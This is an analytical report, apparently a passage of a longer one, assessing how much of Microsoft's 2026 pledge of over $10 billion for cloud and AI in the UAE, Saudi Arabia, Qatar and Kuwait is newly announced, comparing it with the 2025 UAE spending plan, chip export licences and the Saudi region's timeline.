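# How much of Microsoft's 2026 Gulf investment pledge is new: the plan and the company's existing presence in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait

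## What Microsoft announced in September 2026 and what "new" can mean

On 23 September 2026 Microsoft said it would spend more than $10 billion by 2030 in four Gulf states: the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. Gulf governments are investing billions in artificial intelligence to make their economies less dependent on oil and gas, and they hope cheap energy and plentiful land will attract the few companies that build data centres on the largest scale. Microsoft had entered the region years earlier, and by the time of the pledge it had data centres open in the UAE and Qatar, had finished building in Saudi Arabia and had announced plans to build in Kuwait. In November 2025 it had also said it would spend more than $7.9 billion in the UAE alone from 2026 to 2029.

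Most of the $10 billion is probably money that Microsoft had already announced. The total appears to include the 2025 UAE plan, which would leave roughly $2 billion for everything else. Microsoft has not disclosed how much it added to its existing plans.

### The terms of the pledge

The fullest account comes from Reuters' interview with Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, published in Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). It reports that Microsoft will invest more than $10 billion in the four countries "between now and 2030". Some of the money will go to cloud and AI infrastructure. TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) specifies that the sum covers "capital and operating expenditure", so it includes running costs as well as the building that most people would understand from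 Reuters' word "invest". Two Chinese reports, Eastmoney's *微软重金押注中东* (2026) and Sina's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设* (2026), describe the sum the same way.

Some of the wording is imprecise. "More than $10 billion" gives a minimum but no maximum, and the end date is unclear. TradeArabia has the spending running "through 2030", which includes all of that year, while "by 2030" could mean that it stops at the end of 2029. The difference matters because the 2025 UAE plan runs only to the end of 2029. If the September pledge runs a year longer, it would include another year of salaries and power bills in the UAE, and that money would count as newly announced even if Microsoft built nothing extra there.

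The accounts also differ slightly on where the money will go. Reuters says it will go to the four states. TradeArabia, Eastmoney and Sina say it will go to the Middle East, which also includes Israel, where Microsoft runs data centres. They name the four states as the places where the company will expand or work more closely with partners. All of the outlets probably mean the four Gulf states.

Microsoft also promised more than $400 million for undersea and overland cables. Reuters lists this separately, and *К 2030 году Microsoft инвестирует в страны Персидского залива $10 млрд* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, treats it as additional to the $10 billion. ServerNews, summarising a report by the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, also lists environmental aims. Microsoft will look for ways to replenish more water than its Middle Eastern operations use, favour cooling systems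 that consume no water where it can, and work with regulators and utilities so that it can buy more carbon-free electricity. ServerNews gives no cost for any of these aims, and the condition "where it can" leaves Microsoft considerable discretion over cooling.

The pledge is modest by industry standards. Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, called it "a drop in the bucket" next to global AI spending. ServerNews points out that in April 2026 Microsoft said it would invest $10 billion in AI infrastructure in Japan alone, about as much as it pledged for the Gulf.

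### Capital expenditure, running costs and cloud regions

Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets. For a cloud company, these include land, data centre buildings, servers and the specialised chips that run AI models. Operating expenditure is the cost of running the business, such as salaries, rent and electricity. Accountants usually separate this from cost of goods sold, which is the direct cost of delivering what the company sells. Electricity for a sales office is an operating expense, but electricity used to run a customer's software in a data centre counts as cost of goods sold.

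A company that already has offices and data centres in a country will go on paying staff and buying electricity there whether or not it announces a pledge. If a pledge includes running costs, those payments count towards it, so part of the total may not be new. One $10 billion pledge might be almost entirely for new buildings and chips, while another might include several billion dollars for running existing sites. Microsoft has not published the split between capital expenditure and running costs for the September pledge. It did publish one for the UAE in 2025, where about $5.5 billion of the $7.9 billion was capital expenditure and the rest was running costs and cost of goods sold.

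"Capital investment" can mean either capital expenditure or buying a share of another company. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft plans no capital investments in Humain or Qai, the companies that Saudi Arabia and Qatar back to build up their AI industries. Microsoft can still spend heavily on its own data centres in both countries.

Much of the capital goes into cloud regions. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that runs Azure services for customers. Banks, hospitals and ministries often want a region in their own country, because local law requires it or because they want their records under national control. Many regions contain several availability zones, each with its own power, cooling and network, so a fire or a failed substation in one should leave the others running. The UAE region in Dubai has three zones, according to ServerNews.

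A data centre region takes years to build, and Microsoft tends to announce it more than once along the way. Microsoft's list of its data centre news includes entries on its "intent to establish" a region in Kuwait, the completion of construction on three sites in Saudi Arabia, and the opening of the region in Qatar. A project can be announced at each of these stages and again as part of a total for the Gulf, such as the September pledge. Each announcement can be accurate, but a reader who adds them together will count the same project several times.

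### What Brad Smith told Reuters

Smith told Reuters that the $10 billion reflects Microsoft's "ongoing build-out of infrastructure" and "the expansion of operations in the region". An ongoing build-out had begun before September, so some of the money was already going to the Gulf.

Smith then discussed the sum in the context of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026 and brought attacks on Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. He said Microsoft was keeping up every investment it had planned before the war and was "in fact adding to them". He did not say how much it was adding, and his statement would be true whether the addition was $200 million or $4 billion.

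"Expansion of operations" is also vague. It might mean more data centres, or more engineers, sales staff and security specialists, whose pay is operating expenditure.

A breakdown would clear most of this up, but Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could not give one by country or by project, citing factors that included security. Security is a good reason not to give figures for individual projects, since few companies would want to publish a list of their Gulf sites and the value of each after the attacks on Amazon. It is a weaker reason to withhold national totals. In November 2025 Microsoft published a total for the UAE, with capital and running costs shown separately, and an attacker could not use either figure to locate a building. That was before the war, and the company may have become more careful since. But security was only one of the factors, and Geo News does not list the others.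 Some could be commercial, because the four governments compete to be the Gulf's centre for AI and would compare their shares closely.

### Whether the total includes the 2025 UAE plan

One outlet, the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reported outright that the $10 billion includes the $7.9 billion UAE investment plan announced the year before. Its report was a one-sentence item published on 24 September, *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设*.

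That is weak evidence for such an important point. Smith did not mention the UAE plan in the Reuters report. ServerNews mentions it as background on Microsoft's earlier spending but does not say whether the new total includes it. An item on Eastmoney, from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press, appeared forty minutes before TMTPost's and is nearly identical, down to the order of the countries, but lacks the clause about the UAE. Perhaps both translated the same English text and Cailian Press cut the clause, or perhaps an editor at TMTPost remembered the 2025 plan and added it. The source to check is the post Microsoft published on 23 September, *Microsoft strengthens its commitment to the Middle East by investing in technology, digital resilience and people*.

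There are better reasons to believe the clause than TMTPost's word. The pledge is a total for four countries, including the UAE, so it would ordinarily contain whatever Microsoft spends in the UAE up to 2030, unless the company specified that the new money came on top. Smith's remark about an ongoing build-out fits that reading. Microsoft also has an interest in announcing a large number. If the UAE plan were outside the pledge, the company would be preparing to spend about $18 billion in the four countries, and it is hard to see why it would advertise only $10 billion.

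The UAE plan and the September pledge do not match exactly. *Microsoft's $15.2 billion USD investment in the UAE*, a November 2025 post, sets out $7.9 billion of spending from the start of 2026, while "between now and 2030", in the Reuters report on the pledge, starts in late September. Either Microsoft also counts the September total from January, or that total includes only the part of the UAE plan still unspent by the autumn. The categories also differ slightly, because the UAE figure includes cost of goods sold and descriptions of the September pledge name only capital and operating expenditure. Microsoft may be using "operating" loosely to cover all running costs.

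The total therefore probably includes all or most of the $7.9 billion. TMTPost is the only outlet to have said this explicitly, and a clear statement from Microsoft would be stronger evidence than the reasoning above.

### Three meanings of "new"

Press coverage of the pledge applied the word "new" to both the money and the framework. *Microsoft unveils huge spending expansion in Middle East* (Hale, 2026) described "new multi-billion dollar sums going to Gulf States". *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia* (Combs, 2026) called the same announcement, which Microsoft timed to the United Nations General Assembly, a "new framework". A framework can be new even if the money under it is not. The money can be new in at least three ways.

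"New" can mean money that Microsoft has not yet spent. It can also mean newly announced money, which was in no earlier public commitment, or additional money, which Microsoft would not have spent under the plans it held before the pledge, whether or not it had disclosed them.

An imaginary bus company announces in 2025 that it will spend $30 million on electric buses for one city. Some months later, its board approves a $12 million depot in a second city but does not announce it. In September 2026, the board approves another $8 million for chargers, and the company, which has not yet paid for anything, issues a press release announcing a $50 million investment in two cities.

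All $50 million is new if "new" means unspent. Only $20 million is newly announced, because the public has known about the buses for a year. Only the $8 million for chargers is additional money. The press release is accurate, and a newspaper could defend reporting "$50 million in new investment", but the phrase would mislead most of its readers.

Additional spending is the hardest of these to determine, because it depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Suppose the board had privately cut the bus order to $20 million in the spring, then restored it in September. The public would see no difference, and the newly announced sum would still be $20 million. But the additional sum would rise from $8 million to $18 million, because without the September decision the company would not have bought $10 million of the buses. Smith says Microsoft sustained all its pre-war plans, which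 amounts to denying any such cut in the Gulf, but outsiders cannot check this.

Smith also uses a different baseline from the one in the definition. He measures the addition from before the war, that is, from February 2026. He would therefore count anything Microsoft decided to add in April or June, even though it would already have been part of the company's plans by September.

The three meanings of "new" require different evidence. Nearly all of the $10 billion was unspent when Microsoft announced it, because the period it covers lay almost entirely ahead. The exception is any money the company had spent in the UAE since January, if the total includes it. Anyone can estimate the newly announced part by comparing the pledge with what Microsoft had already made public in each country. Most of that comparison concerns the UAE, where Microsoft had published a figure of $7.9 billion. Measuring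 the additional part would require Microsoft's internal budgets from before 23 September, and the public has only Smith's statement that the company is adding something.

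## The United Arab Emirates: what was already built and promised

Before September 2026, Microsoft had built and promised more in the UAE than in any other Gulf country. The company had run two cloud regions there since 2019, had US permission to import a large quantity of AI chips, and had published its spending plans up to 2029. Under its 2025 UAE plan, yearly spending stays close to the 2023 to 2025 level, with slightly less going to buildings and equipment and more to running costs.

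### The cloud regions in Dubai and Abu Dhabi

Microsoft opened its first two cloud regions in the Middle East, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, in June 2019 (Microsoft, 2019). Customers could use Azure and Office 365, the company's email and document software, from the first day. Early users included Dubai Airports, Etihad Airways and Mashreq Bank. Microsoft had worked with the authorities in both cities so that government bodies could adopt the service, and it was the first cloud provider in the UAE to earn a certificate from the Dubai Electronic Security Center.

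The two regions now have different uses. Microsoft's *Azure regions list* shows that the Dubai region, UAE North, has availability zones and no restriction on who may use it. It lists no zones for the Abu Dhabi region, UAE Central, where customers must ask Microsoft for access. Microsoft keeps restricted regions for particular purposes, such as disaster recovery. It has paired UAE Central with UAE North, so a bank that runs its systems in Dubai can keep a backup in Abu Dhabi. A company that only wants to rent computing power in the UAE will normally use the Dubai region.

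Microsoft added the Dubai zones after the region opened. Emirates Group, Commercial Bank of Dubai and First Abu Dhabi Bank were among the organisations that moved systems into them, according to Martechvibe's *Microsoft Launches Azure Availability Zones in UAE*. Microsoft says it offers close to 100% of its foundational and mainstream Azure services in the UAE.

The company has since been adding AI services. Digital Watch's *Microsoft strengthens UAE AI infrastructure* describes a plan to process requests to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, inside the country from early 2026. A ministry could use the assistant without sending its documents to a data centre abroad. Microsoft intended to run the service for qualifying UAE organisations from Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

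Microsoft gave no construction cost when it opened the regions, and the spending totals it later published for the UAE start in 2023. The figures below therefore exclude the original data centres and understate Microsoft's full investment in the country by an unknown amount.

### The $15.2 billion announced in November 2025

On 3 November 2025 Microsoft said its investment in the UAE would total $15.2 billion between 2023 and the end of 2029. The total begins with an AI initiative that the company started in 2023 with encouragement from the US and UAE governments. Much of that work involved G42, the UAE's national AI company.

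| | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 to 2029 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 shares | $1.5 billion | none listed | $1.5 billion |
| Capital expenditure | more than $4.6 billion | more than $5.5 billion | more than $10.1 billion |
| Operating expenditure and cost of goods sold | more than $1.2 billion | almost $2.4 billion | about $3.6 billion |
| Total | just over $7.3 billion | more than $7.9 billion | $15.2 billion |

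Microsoft had therefore already invested nearly half of the $15.2 billion, or would have within eight weeks. Some coverage obscured this. Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) ran with a caption about the company's "planned $15.2 billion investment". The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest $7.9 billion in AI infrastructure and talent* led with the part still to come.

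The G42 shares also need to be counted separately from Microsoft's other spending. The company bought them once, in 2024, and the purchase did not itself add a data centre to its network. Including them would make Microsoft's earlier spending in the UAE look faster than it was.

Some of the $7.9 billion may have been public before November 2025. EnterpriseAM reported that Microsoft and its partners had earlier announced plans to invest $5.1 billion in the UAE's data centre regions over four years, in an agreement that followed the purchase of G42 shares. In November 2025, Microsoft planned $5.5 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 to 2029. If Microsoft were to provide all $5.1 billion within those years, only about $400 million of that capital expenditure would be new. The new amount is probably higher, because partners were to pay some of the $5.1 billion and part of the four-year period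 may have fallen before 2026.

The overlap makes little difference to judging the September 2026 pledge, because both the $5.1 billion and the $7.9 billion were public at least ten months before Smith spoke to Reuters. It does mean that Microsoft had probably already repackaged its UAE money once.

### Spending per year

The two periods in the November 2025 statement differ in length, so their totals are hard to compare directly. The first covers three calendar years and the second covers four. Dividing each sum by the number of years, and leaving out the G42 shares, gives these averages:

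| Average per year | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 to 2029 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $1.53 billion | $1.38 billion | down 10% |
| Operating expenditure and cost of goods sold | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion | up 50% |
| Total without G42 shares | $1.93 billion | $1.98 billion | up 2% |

The UAE plan does not support TradeArabia's statement, in its summary of the September 2026 pledge, that Microsoft is accelerating its cloud and AI expansion across the four Gulf states. Total spending rises by only 2%, which ordinary inflation would more than cancel over the three and a half years between the midpoints of the two periods. Capital expenditure, the part that pays for expansion, falls.

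The increase is all in running costs, which rise from $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion a year. The rise mostly reflects sites Microsoft had already built, along with any that open during the plan.

These averages are approximate because Microsoft rounded the underlying figures and gave most of them as minimums ("more than" or "just over"). The "almost $2.4 billion" of running costs is instead a maximum. If the company rounded everything down to the nearest $100 million, the total could have risen by anything from almost nothing to about 3%. Rounding is less likely to explain the fall in capital expenditure. To match the earlier pace, Microsoft would have to spend about $6.1 billion on capital projects over the four years, which it would be unlikely to describe as "more than $5.5 billion".

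The slowdown may be larger if Microsoft's first period of spending began later than January 2023. In early November 2025 the company wrote that it had begun the initiative "roughly two and a half years ago", which suggests the spring of 2023. If the count starts in May, the first period lasted 32 months instead of 36, and spending averaged about $2.2 billion a year. Under the plan for 2026 to 2029, average yearly spending would then fall by about 9% and capital expenditure by a fifth.

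An average also doesn't show how spending varies from year to year. Companies usually know more about next year's projects than about those three years away, so Microsoft may have planned to spend heavily in 2026 and 2027 and less afterwards, or it may have left later projects out of the total because it had not approved them. At an even pace, Microsoft would have spent about $1.4 billion of the $7.9 billion by the time of the September 2026 pledge. If the pledge runs to the end of 2030, the additional year would cost about $2 billion at that pace.

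Microsoft could still be accelerating, because these figures would miss higher spending in the other three countries or an increase in its UAE budget after November 2025. Demand in the UAE gave it a commercial reason to raise that budget. Smith told Bloomberg that autumn that Microsoft was seeing "an explosion in demand" there, as The Decoder reported. Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age people in the UAE using AI then rose from 59.4% at the time of the plan to 70.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft AI Diffusion Report highlights the UAE’s continued progress in AI adoption*. But the September pledge includes no national figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the UAE budget went up.

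Computing capacity can also grow much faster than spending, because each new generation of chips provides more computing per dollar. Microsoft's US export licences for the UAE show how large that difference can be.

### AI chips and export licences

Microsoft runs AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The US government controls exports of the most powerful GPUs, made by the American company Nvidia, partly because officials fear they could reach China through third countries. For years, Microsoft needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send these chips to its own data centres in the UAE.

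Licences from the Biden administration let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more. The Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's government press service, rounded the combined total to over 80,000.

An "A100 equivalent" is the computing power of one A100, an older Nvidia chip. The first group of licences covered A100s and two faster models, the H100 and H200. The second covered the GB300, which is faster still. Both groups therefore covered fewer chips than the number of A100 equivalents. If one GB300 did the work of ten A100s, for example, about 6,000 of them would use up the second allowance. The Decoder overlooked the difference and reported a shipment of "60,400 new processors".

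The second allowance would bring Microsoft's total in the UAE to 81,900 A100 equivalents, almost four times what it had before. Its capital expenditure would fall slightly over roughly the same years. Computing capacity can still grow because a GB300 costs far less per calculation than the chips Microsoft installed in 2023. The $5.5 billion Microsoft set aside for AI and cloud infrastructure almost certainly includes the newly allowed chips, so adding their value to it would count them twice.

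It is unclear how many of the licensed chips have arrived. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that the earlier licences had "enabled" it to accumulate its 21,500 equivalents, so those chips were already in the country. It wrote that the newer licences "enable us to ship" the rest, which shows only that it had permission to ship them. There appears to be no public count of deliveries since then, so the licensed figure is best treated as an upper limit on what Microsoft had shipped under those licences by mid-2026.

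In July 2026 the United States removed that limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which manages export controls within the Commerce Department, moved the UAE into a group of countries with easier access to American technology. The rule took effect on 10 July and names organisations that may receive advanced chips without a licence, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Microsoft is one of them, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*.

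The change came ten weeks before the September pledge. When Microsoft drew up its 2025 UAE plan, it could not be sure of importing more chips than the licences allowed. By September 2026 it could send as many to the UAE as it could buy, power and house. That could have led the company to spend more there than it had planned, for a reason unrelated to the Iran war. But Microsoft has not linked the rule to the pledge, and it may have assumed in 2025 that it would get more licences.

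The same rule weakened Microsoft's advantage in getting chips into the UAE. Microsoft had been one of the few companies with licences under Biden and the first to receive one under Trump. Freifeld lists Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Oracle among the other American companies that no longer need them, and G42 can now import the chips too. Microsoft may have to spend more to keep its position in the UAE, or rivals may take some of the demand it had expected to serve.

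Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, attacked the rule because of reported concerns that technology sent to the UAE could reach China, and because the Emirati royal behind G42 had bought a stake in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Her complaint was about G42 and MGX, an Emirati investment company, and she did not single out Microsoft. A future administration could tighten the rule again, and data centres take long enough to build that Microsoft has to consider that possibility.

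Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group, so Microsoft can move advanced chips into the UAE more easily than into Saudi Arabia, where it has just finished building its next Gulf cloud region. This may affect how Microsoft divides the money it pledged in September.

### The 200-megawatt expansion

Two days after publishing its spending figures, Microsoft announced the largest known project in the plan. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft and G42 unveil major data centre expansion* (2025) reported on 5 November that the two companies would add 200 megawatts of data centre capacity in the UAE through Khazna Data Centers, a G42 subsidiary.

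Companies describe their data centres in megawatts, the most electricity a site can draw at any moment, because the power supply limits how many chips they can run. The cost of a site can't be worked out from its megawatts alone, because it depends heavily on the equipment inside. A hall full of the newest AI chips costs many times as much as the same hall with ordinary servers.

The 200-megawatt project was part of the $15.2 billion investment Microsoft had just announced. In its post of 3 November, Microsoft wrote that its $5.5 billion of capital expenditure included "new steps we will share publicly in Abu Dhabi this week". The joint press release, carried in Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE’s digital future with major data centre expansion*, also presented the project as part of the $15.2 billion. If the September 2026 pledge includes the 2025 UAE plan, it covers this project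 too.

The companies expected the expansion to "start coming online before the end of 2026", which Microsoft could achieve by switching on a single hall. EnterpriseAM shortened this to say that the upgrade would come online by then, which suggests that all 200 megawatts would be ready.

As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, neither company appears to have announced an opening. This is weak evidence of a delay, because there is still time and Gulf operators may be saying less about new sites since the attacks on Amazon. A late opening would move some of the expansion's cost into 2027, but the expansion still wouldn't be new, because it was already public in 2025.

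Khazna's role might also help explain why capital expenditure falls while running costs rise. If Khazna pays for the buildings and Microsoft rents space in them, Microsoft could record as rent some of what it would otherwise have recorded as construction. This depends on the contract, because accountants treat some long leases much like purchases. If Microsoft wanted to own the servers and chips, it would still have to pay for them, and they are usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre.

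Microsoft's expansion is separate from Stargate UAE, a much larger data centre project that G42 leads with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The two are easy to confuse because both involve G42 and have similar targets. According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, the first phase of Stargate UAE is also 200 megawatts and due by the end of 2026. Its opening would not mean that Microsoft's capacity was ready.

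### Staff, engineering and training

In November 2025 Microsoft had almost 1,000 full-time employees and related staff in the UAE, including nearly 100 engineers. That year it had opened an engineering centre in Abu Dhabi, where staff develop Microsoft products and help organisations in the region use its software. It had also opened a research lab that applies AI to humanitarian problems in the Middle East and Africa.

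The Decoder described the plan's $2.4 billion in running costs as money for "operating costs and new hires". Hiring can account for only a small part of it. The sum works out at about $600 million a year, or $600,000 for each person then working for Microsoft in the UAE. Few companies pay anything like that on average, so most of the money probably goes on electricity, rent and the other costs of running data centres.

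In November 2024, Microsoft also promised to train one million people in the UAE by the end of 2027, and it repeated the promise in the spending statement a year later. Three days after that statement, it announced more detailed programmes under the same target, including AI credentials for 55,000 federal employees and courses for 150,000 pupils at GEMS, the country's largest private school company. Neither of the 2025 posts gives a cost for the training. Microsoft dated a related programme for 120,000 government employees to October 2025 in one post and to the previous year in the other, so it is unclear when it first made that commitment.

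Some of the "expansion of operations" that Smith mentioned in September 2026 could take place at the Abu Dhabi engineering centre, since Microsoft had already said it hoped to enlarge its engineering teams. This would cost little compared with data centres. Hiring another 100 engineers at $300,000 each would double the engineering staff and add $30 million a year, or about 1.5% of what Microsoft already planned to spend in the UAE.

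## Saudi Arabia: a cloud region built before the pledge

Microsoft finished the buildings for its Saudi cloud region almost two years before the September 2026 pledge. Three weeks before the pledge, it told customers they could use the region from November, but the region had apparently still not opened in early December. Microsoft does not seem to have published a cost for the region, and the only public figure, $2.1 billion, came from a Saudi minister in 2023. Microsoft will probably install much of the equipment after the region opens, so it could spend heavily in Saudi Arabia up to 2030 without starting a new project.

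### From the first announcement to December 2026

Microsoft announced its "intention to invest" in a Saudi cloud region on 6 February 2023 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh (Microsoft, 2023). It gave no price or opening date.

On 2 December of the following year, Microsoft (2024) said it had completed construction on all three sites and expected the region to be available in 2026. The sites still needed hardware, since Microsoft wrote that they "will be equipped" with it.

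A year later, Gad (2025), in *Microsoft finishes three Azure availability zones in Saudi Arabia*, relayed a Saudi Press Agency report that Microsoft had announced the completion of the same three sites. "Completion" may have included the equipment this time, but a reader who had missed the 2024 statement would have thought the report described new construction. In December 2025, Microsoft's president for the Middle East and Africa, Yazbeck, still gave the opening date only as 2026 in *Building the Foundations for Saudi Arabia's AI-Powered Future*.

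On 10 February Microsoft (2026) narrowed the date to the fourth quarter, when customers could run "cloud workloads" (their own software and data) from the Saudi sites. The Iran war began eighteen days later, but Microsoft publicly kept to that timetable. At the next LEAP conference, on 31 August, Microsoft (2026) said the region would be available in November.

It probably missed that date. Ifynx, a software company with clients in Saudi Arabia, checked the region's status on 28 November for *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026). Microsoft's own list of regions, last updated six days earlier, still marked Saudi Arabia East as "coming soon". No opening appears to have been reported since.

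As Ifynx cautions, the label does not prove a delay, because documentation often changes only on the day a region opens. But Microsoft has publicised every earlier stage of this project and would be unlikely to open the region without announcing it. A June copy of Microsoft's list did not include the Saudi region at all, so its appearance since then is a small sign of progress. If the region opens in December, Microsoft will have missed the date it gave in August but kept its February promise.

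Microsoft has not explained why the finished buildings needed about two years to open. The wait is odd because its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in autumn 2025 that the company had spent the past few years short of space and power for its chips, not chips, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Saudi regulators may have needed time to check the sites, or Microsoft may have been waiting for power or for the US permission it still needs to import advanced chips into Saudi Arabia.

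### Location and expected customers

Microsoft lists the region's location as Dammam, in the Eastern Province, the centre of the Saudi oil industry. The region has three availability zones but, unlike the Dubai region, no partner region to take over if a disaster affects the whole area. A Saudi bank that wants a distant backup without sending data abroad would need another provider, such as Oracle, which has regions in Jeddah and Riyadh.

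Microsoft expects to serve government bodies, regulated industries and other private companies. It has not named the first customers or listed the services that will be ready at launch, but it has publicised several Saudi organisations that already use its cloud. The Ministry of Education runs Madrasati, a remote-learning platform for 7 million students and teachers, on Azure. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority used Azure to build and train ALLaM, an Arabic language model. In its February 2026 statement, Microsoft also described work with Acwa, a power and water company, and Qiddiya, one of the country's largest property developments.

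Until the region opens, these customers have to use Microsoft data centres in other countries. If they move their systems to Dammam, some of Microsoft's spending on servers and electricity will move with them. That spending would be new to Saudi Arabia, but Microsoft's worldwide total might hardly change.

Microsoft is also behind two rivals in opening a Saudi cloud region. Oracle opened one in Jeddah in 2020 and Google opened one in Dammam in 2023, while Amazon planned to open its own in December 2026. Middle East AI News argues that keeping data inside the kingdom removes the main legal obstacle to banks and state bodies using Azure. But many of those organisations may already have signed with a rival, so it is hard to predict how quickly Microsoft's Saudi sites will fill up.

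### Training and the regional headquarters

Microsoft has trained many people in Saudi Arabia, but its totals are hard to compare. In December 2024 it aimed to give 100,000 people AI skills by 2025. Gad reported that more than one million people had benefited from its joint training programmes by November 2025. In August 2026 Microsoft gave a total of 1.6 million and repeated its target of three million by 2030. The later totals include students and teachers, and cover digital skills as well as AI.

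The starting date is also unclear. Microsoft executive Zainab Al Amin told the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah that the company had trained about 1.6 million people "since April" (*مايكروسوفت لـ "الاقتصادية"*, 2026). If she meant April 2026, the overall total should be much higher than 1.6 million, because Microsoft had already trained people before then.

Microsoft has not given a cost for the training, but it is probably small. At $20 a person, teaching the remaining 1.4 million people would cost $28 million, or about 0.3% of the September pledge.

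Microsoft also has a regional headquarters in Saudi Arabia. It opened in 2023, when the government had set a deadline for foreign firms to move their regional headquarters to the country and so be able to compete for government contracts. In February 2026 Microsoft said it was expanding the headquarters, and in August it said it would open an Innovation Hub in November, where customers can try its technology. Some of the "expansion of operations" that Smith mentioned in September was therefore already public.

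### The $2.1 billion figure

The figure comes from Abdullah Al-Swaha, the Saudi communications minister, who opened LEAP on the day Microsoft announced the region. According to his ministry's summary, *LEAP 23 Announces Investments worth over $9 Billion* (MCIT, 2023), he listed Microsoft among the investors, with $2.1 billion for a "hyperscale cloud in the Kingdom" (one that runs on very large data centres). He almost certainly meant the new region.

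He did not say when Microsoft would spend the money, according to a Reuters report in AGBI, *Global tech giants to invest more than $9bn in Saudi Arabia* (2023). It is also unclear whether the sum covered only buildings and equipment or included running costs.

Microsoft gave no figure in its own announcement that day or in its statements in December 2024, February 2026 and August 2026. Amazon said it planned to spend $5.3 billion on its Saudi region, which will also have three availability zones, and on training local developers (Fortune, 2024). The minister's figure for Microsoft is about 40% of Amazon's. Microsoft may have planned a smaller region, or the two sums may cover different periods. The minister spoke in early 2023, before the AI boom pushed the industry's chip spending to its present level, so Microsoft's plans may have grown since.

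Subtracting the $7.9 billion UAE plan from the $10 billion pledge also leaves $2.1 billion, but this is almost certainly a coincidence. Some of the money the minister announced must have gone into the buildings Microsoft finished in 2024, and the non-UAE part of the pledge has to cover Qatar and Kuwait as well.

Microsoft publishes one large figure for Saudi Arabia, but it is a forecast of revenue, not a promise to invest. A study the company sponsored estimates that Microsoft, its partners and its customers will generate $44 billion in new revenue for the Saudi economy from 2027 to 2030. Most of those sales would be made by other businesses. The study attributes 13.4% of the total, or about $5.9 billion, to the new cloud region.

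### Why a finished region keeps costing money

Microsoft spends more on equipment than on buildings. Microsoft (2026) reported $41 billion of capital expenditure in three months on an earnings call in July. Roughly two thirds went on short-lived assets, mainly the processors that run ordinary software and AI models. The rest went on long-lived assets, such as data centre sites.

Microsoft doesn't need to buy all the equipment for a region before it opens. According to CRN, Hood said the company matches its purchases of short-lived equipment to the length of customers' contracts, which reduces the risk of buying too much. A region that has not opened has few contracts, so Microsoft has good reason to open the Saudi sites partly empty and add servers as customers arrive.

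Suppose a company spends $500 million on the buildings for a region and plans to put $1 billion of equipment in them, the same two-to-one ratio as in Microsoft's July figures. If the region opens with a quarter of the equipment installed, the company has spent $750 million by opening day and still has $750 million to spend on equipment, long after it finished the buildings. The ratio in Saudi Arabia could be quite different, because Microsoft's worldwide figures include both replacement servers for old sites and buildings that are not yet full.

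Replacing equipment in Saudi Arabia will matter more after the pledge ends. Part of Microsoft's capital expenditure goes on replacing worn-out servers and network equipment, according to an account of an earlier earnings call by the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that in July 2026 the company raised the useful life it assumes for its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. If servers last about six years, a building could house four generations of them, but servers installed at the Saudi sites in 2026 would not need replacing until about 2032, after the pledge ends. Replacements before 2030 should therefore cost Microsoft much more in the UAE, where its regions opened in 2019.

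Running costs become substantial once customers start using the region. Microsoft has not published the region's power capacity, but a site that drew a steady 50 megawatts would use 438 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $31 million a year, or a little over $120 million from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Staff, maintenance and network connections would cost extra. All of these running costs count towards the September pledge.

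Some of Microsoft's spending on the Saudi cloud region after September 2026 should not count as newly announced, even though the company had never put a price on the region. Microsoft had already promised to open three zones and run them for customers, so the money for the servers, staff and electricity they need belongs to the old project. Nobody outside the company can say how much that is, which makes it hard to decide how much of the spending is newly announced.

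A second Saudi region would be new spending, because Microsoft would have to pay for new land, buildings and equipment. It would also give customers the distant backup that Dammam alone cannot offer. The company does not appear to have announced one. Microsoft could also fit far more AI chips into the existing sites than it planned in 2023. That extra spending would be new too, but outsiders have no original budget to compare it with, so they could not distinguish it from the cost of filling the region as planned.

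## Qatar and Kuwait: one working cloud region and one announced

Microsoft has run a cloud region in Qatar since August 2022. It announced one for Kuwait in March 2025, but there appear to be no reports that construction had begun by early December 2026. The company does not seem to have published a budget for either region. More spending in Qatar would mostly maintain or enlarge the existing region. Kuwait still needs an entire region, so it may account for much of the remaining construction outside the UAE.

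### How Qatar got its region

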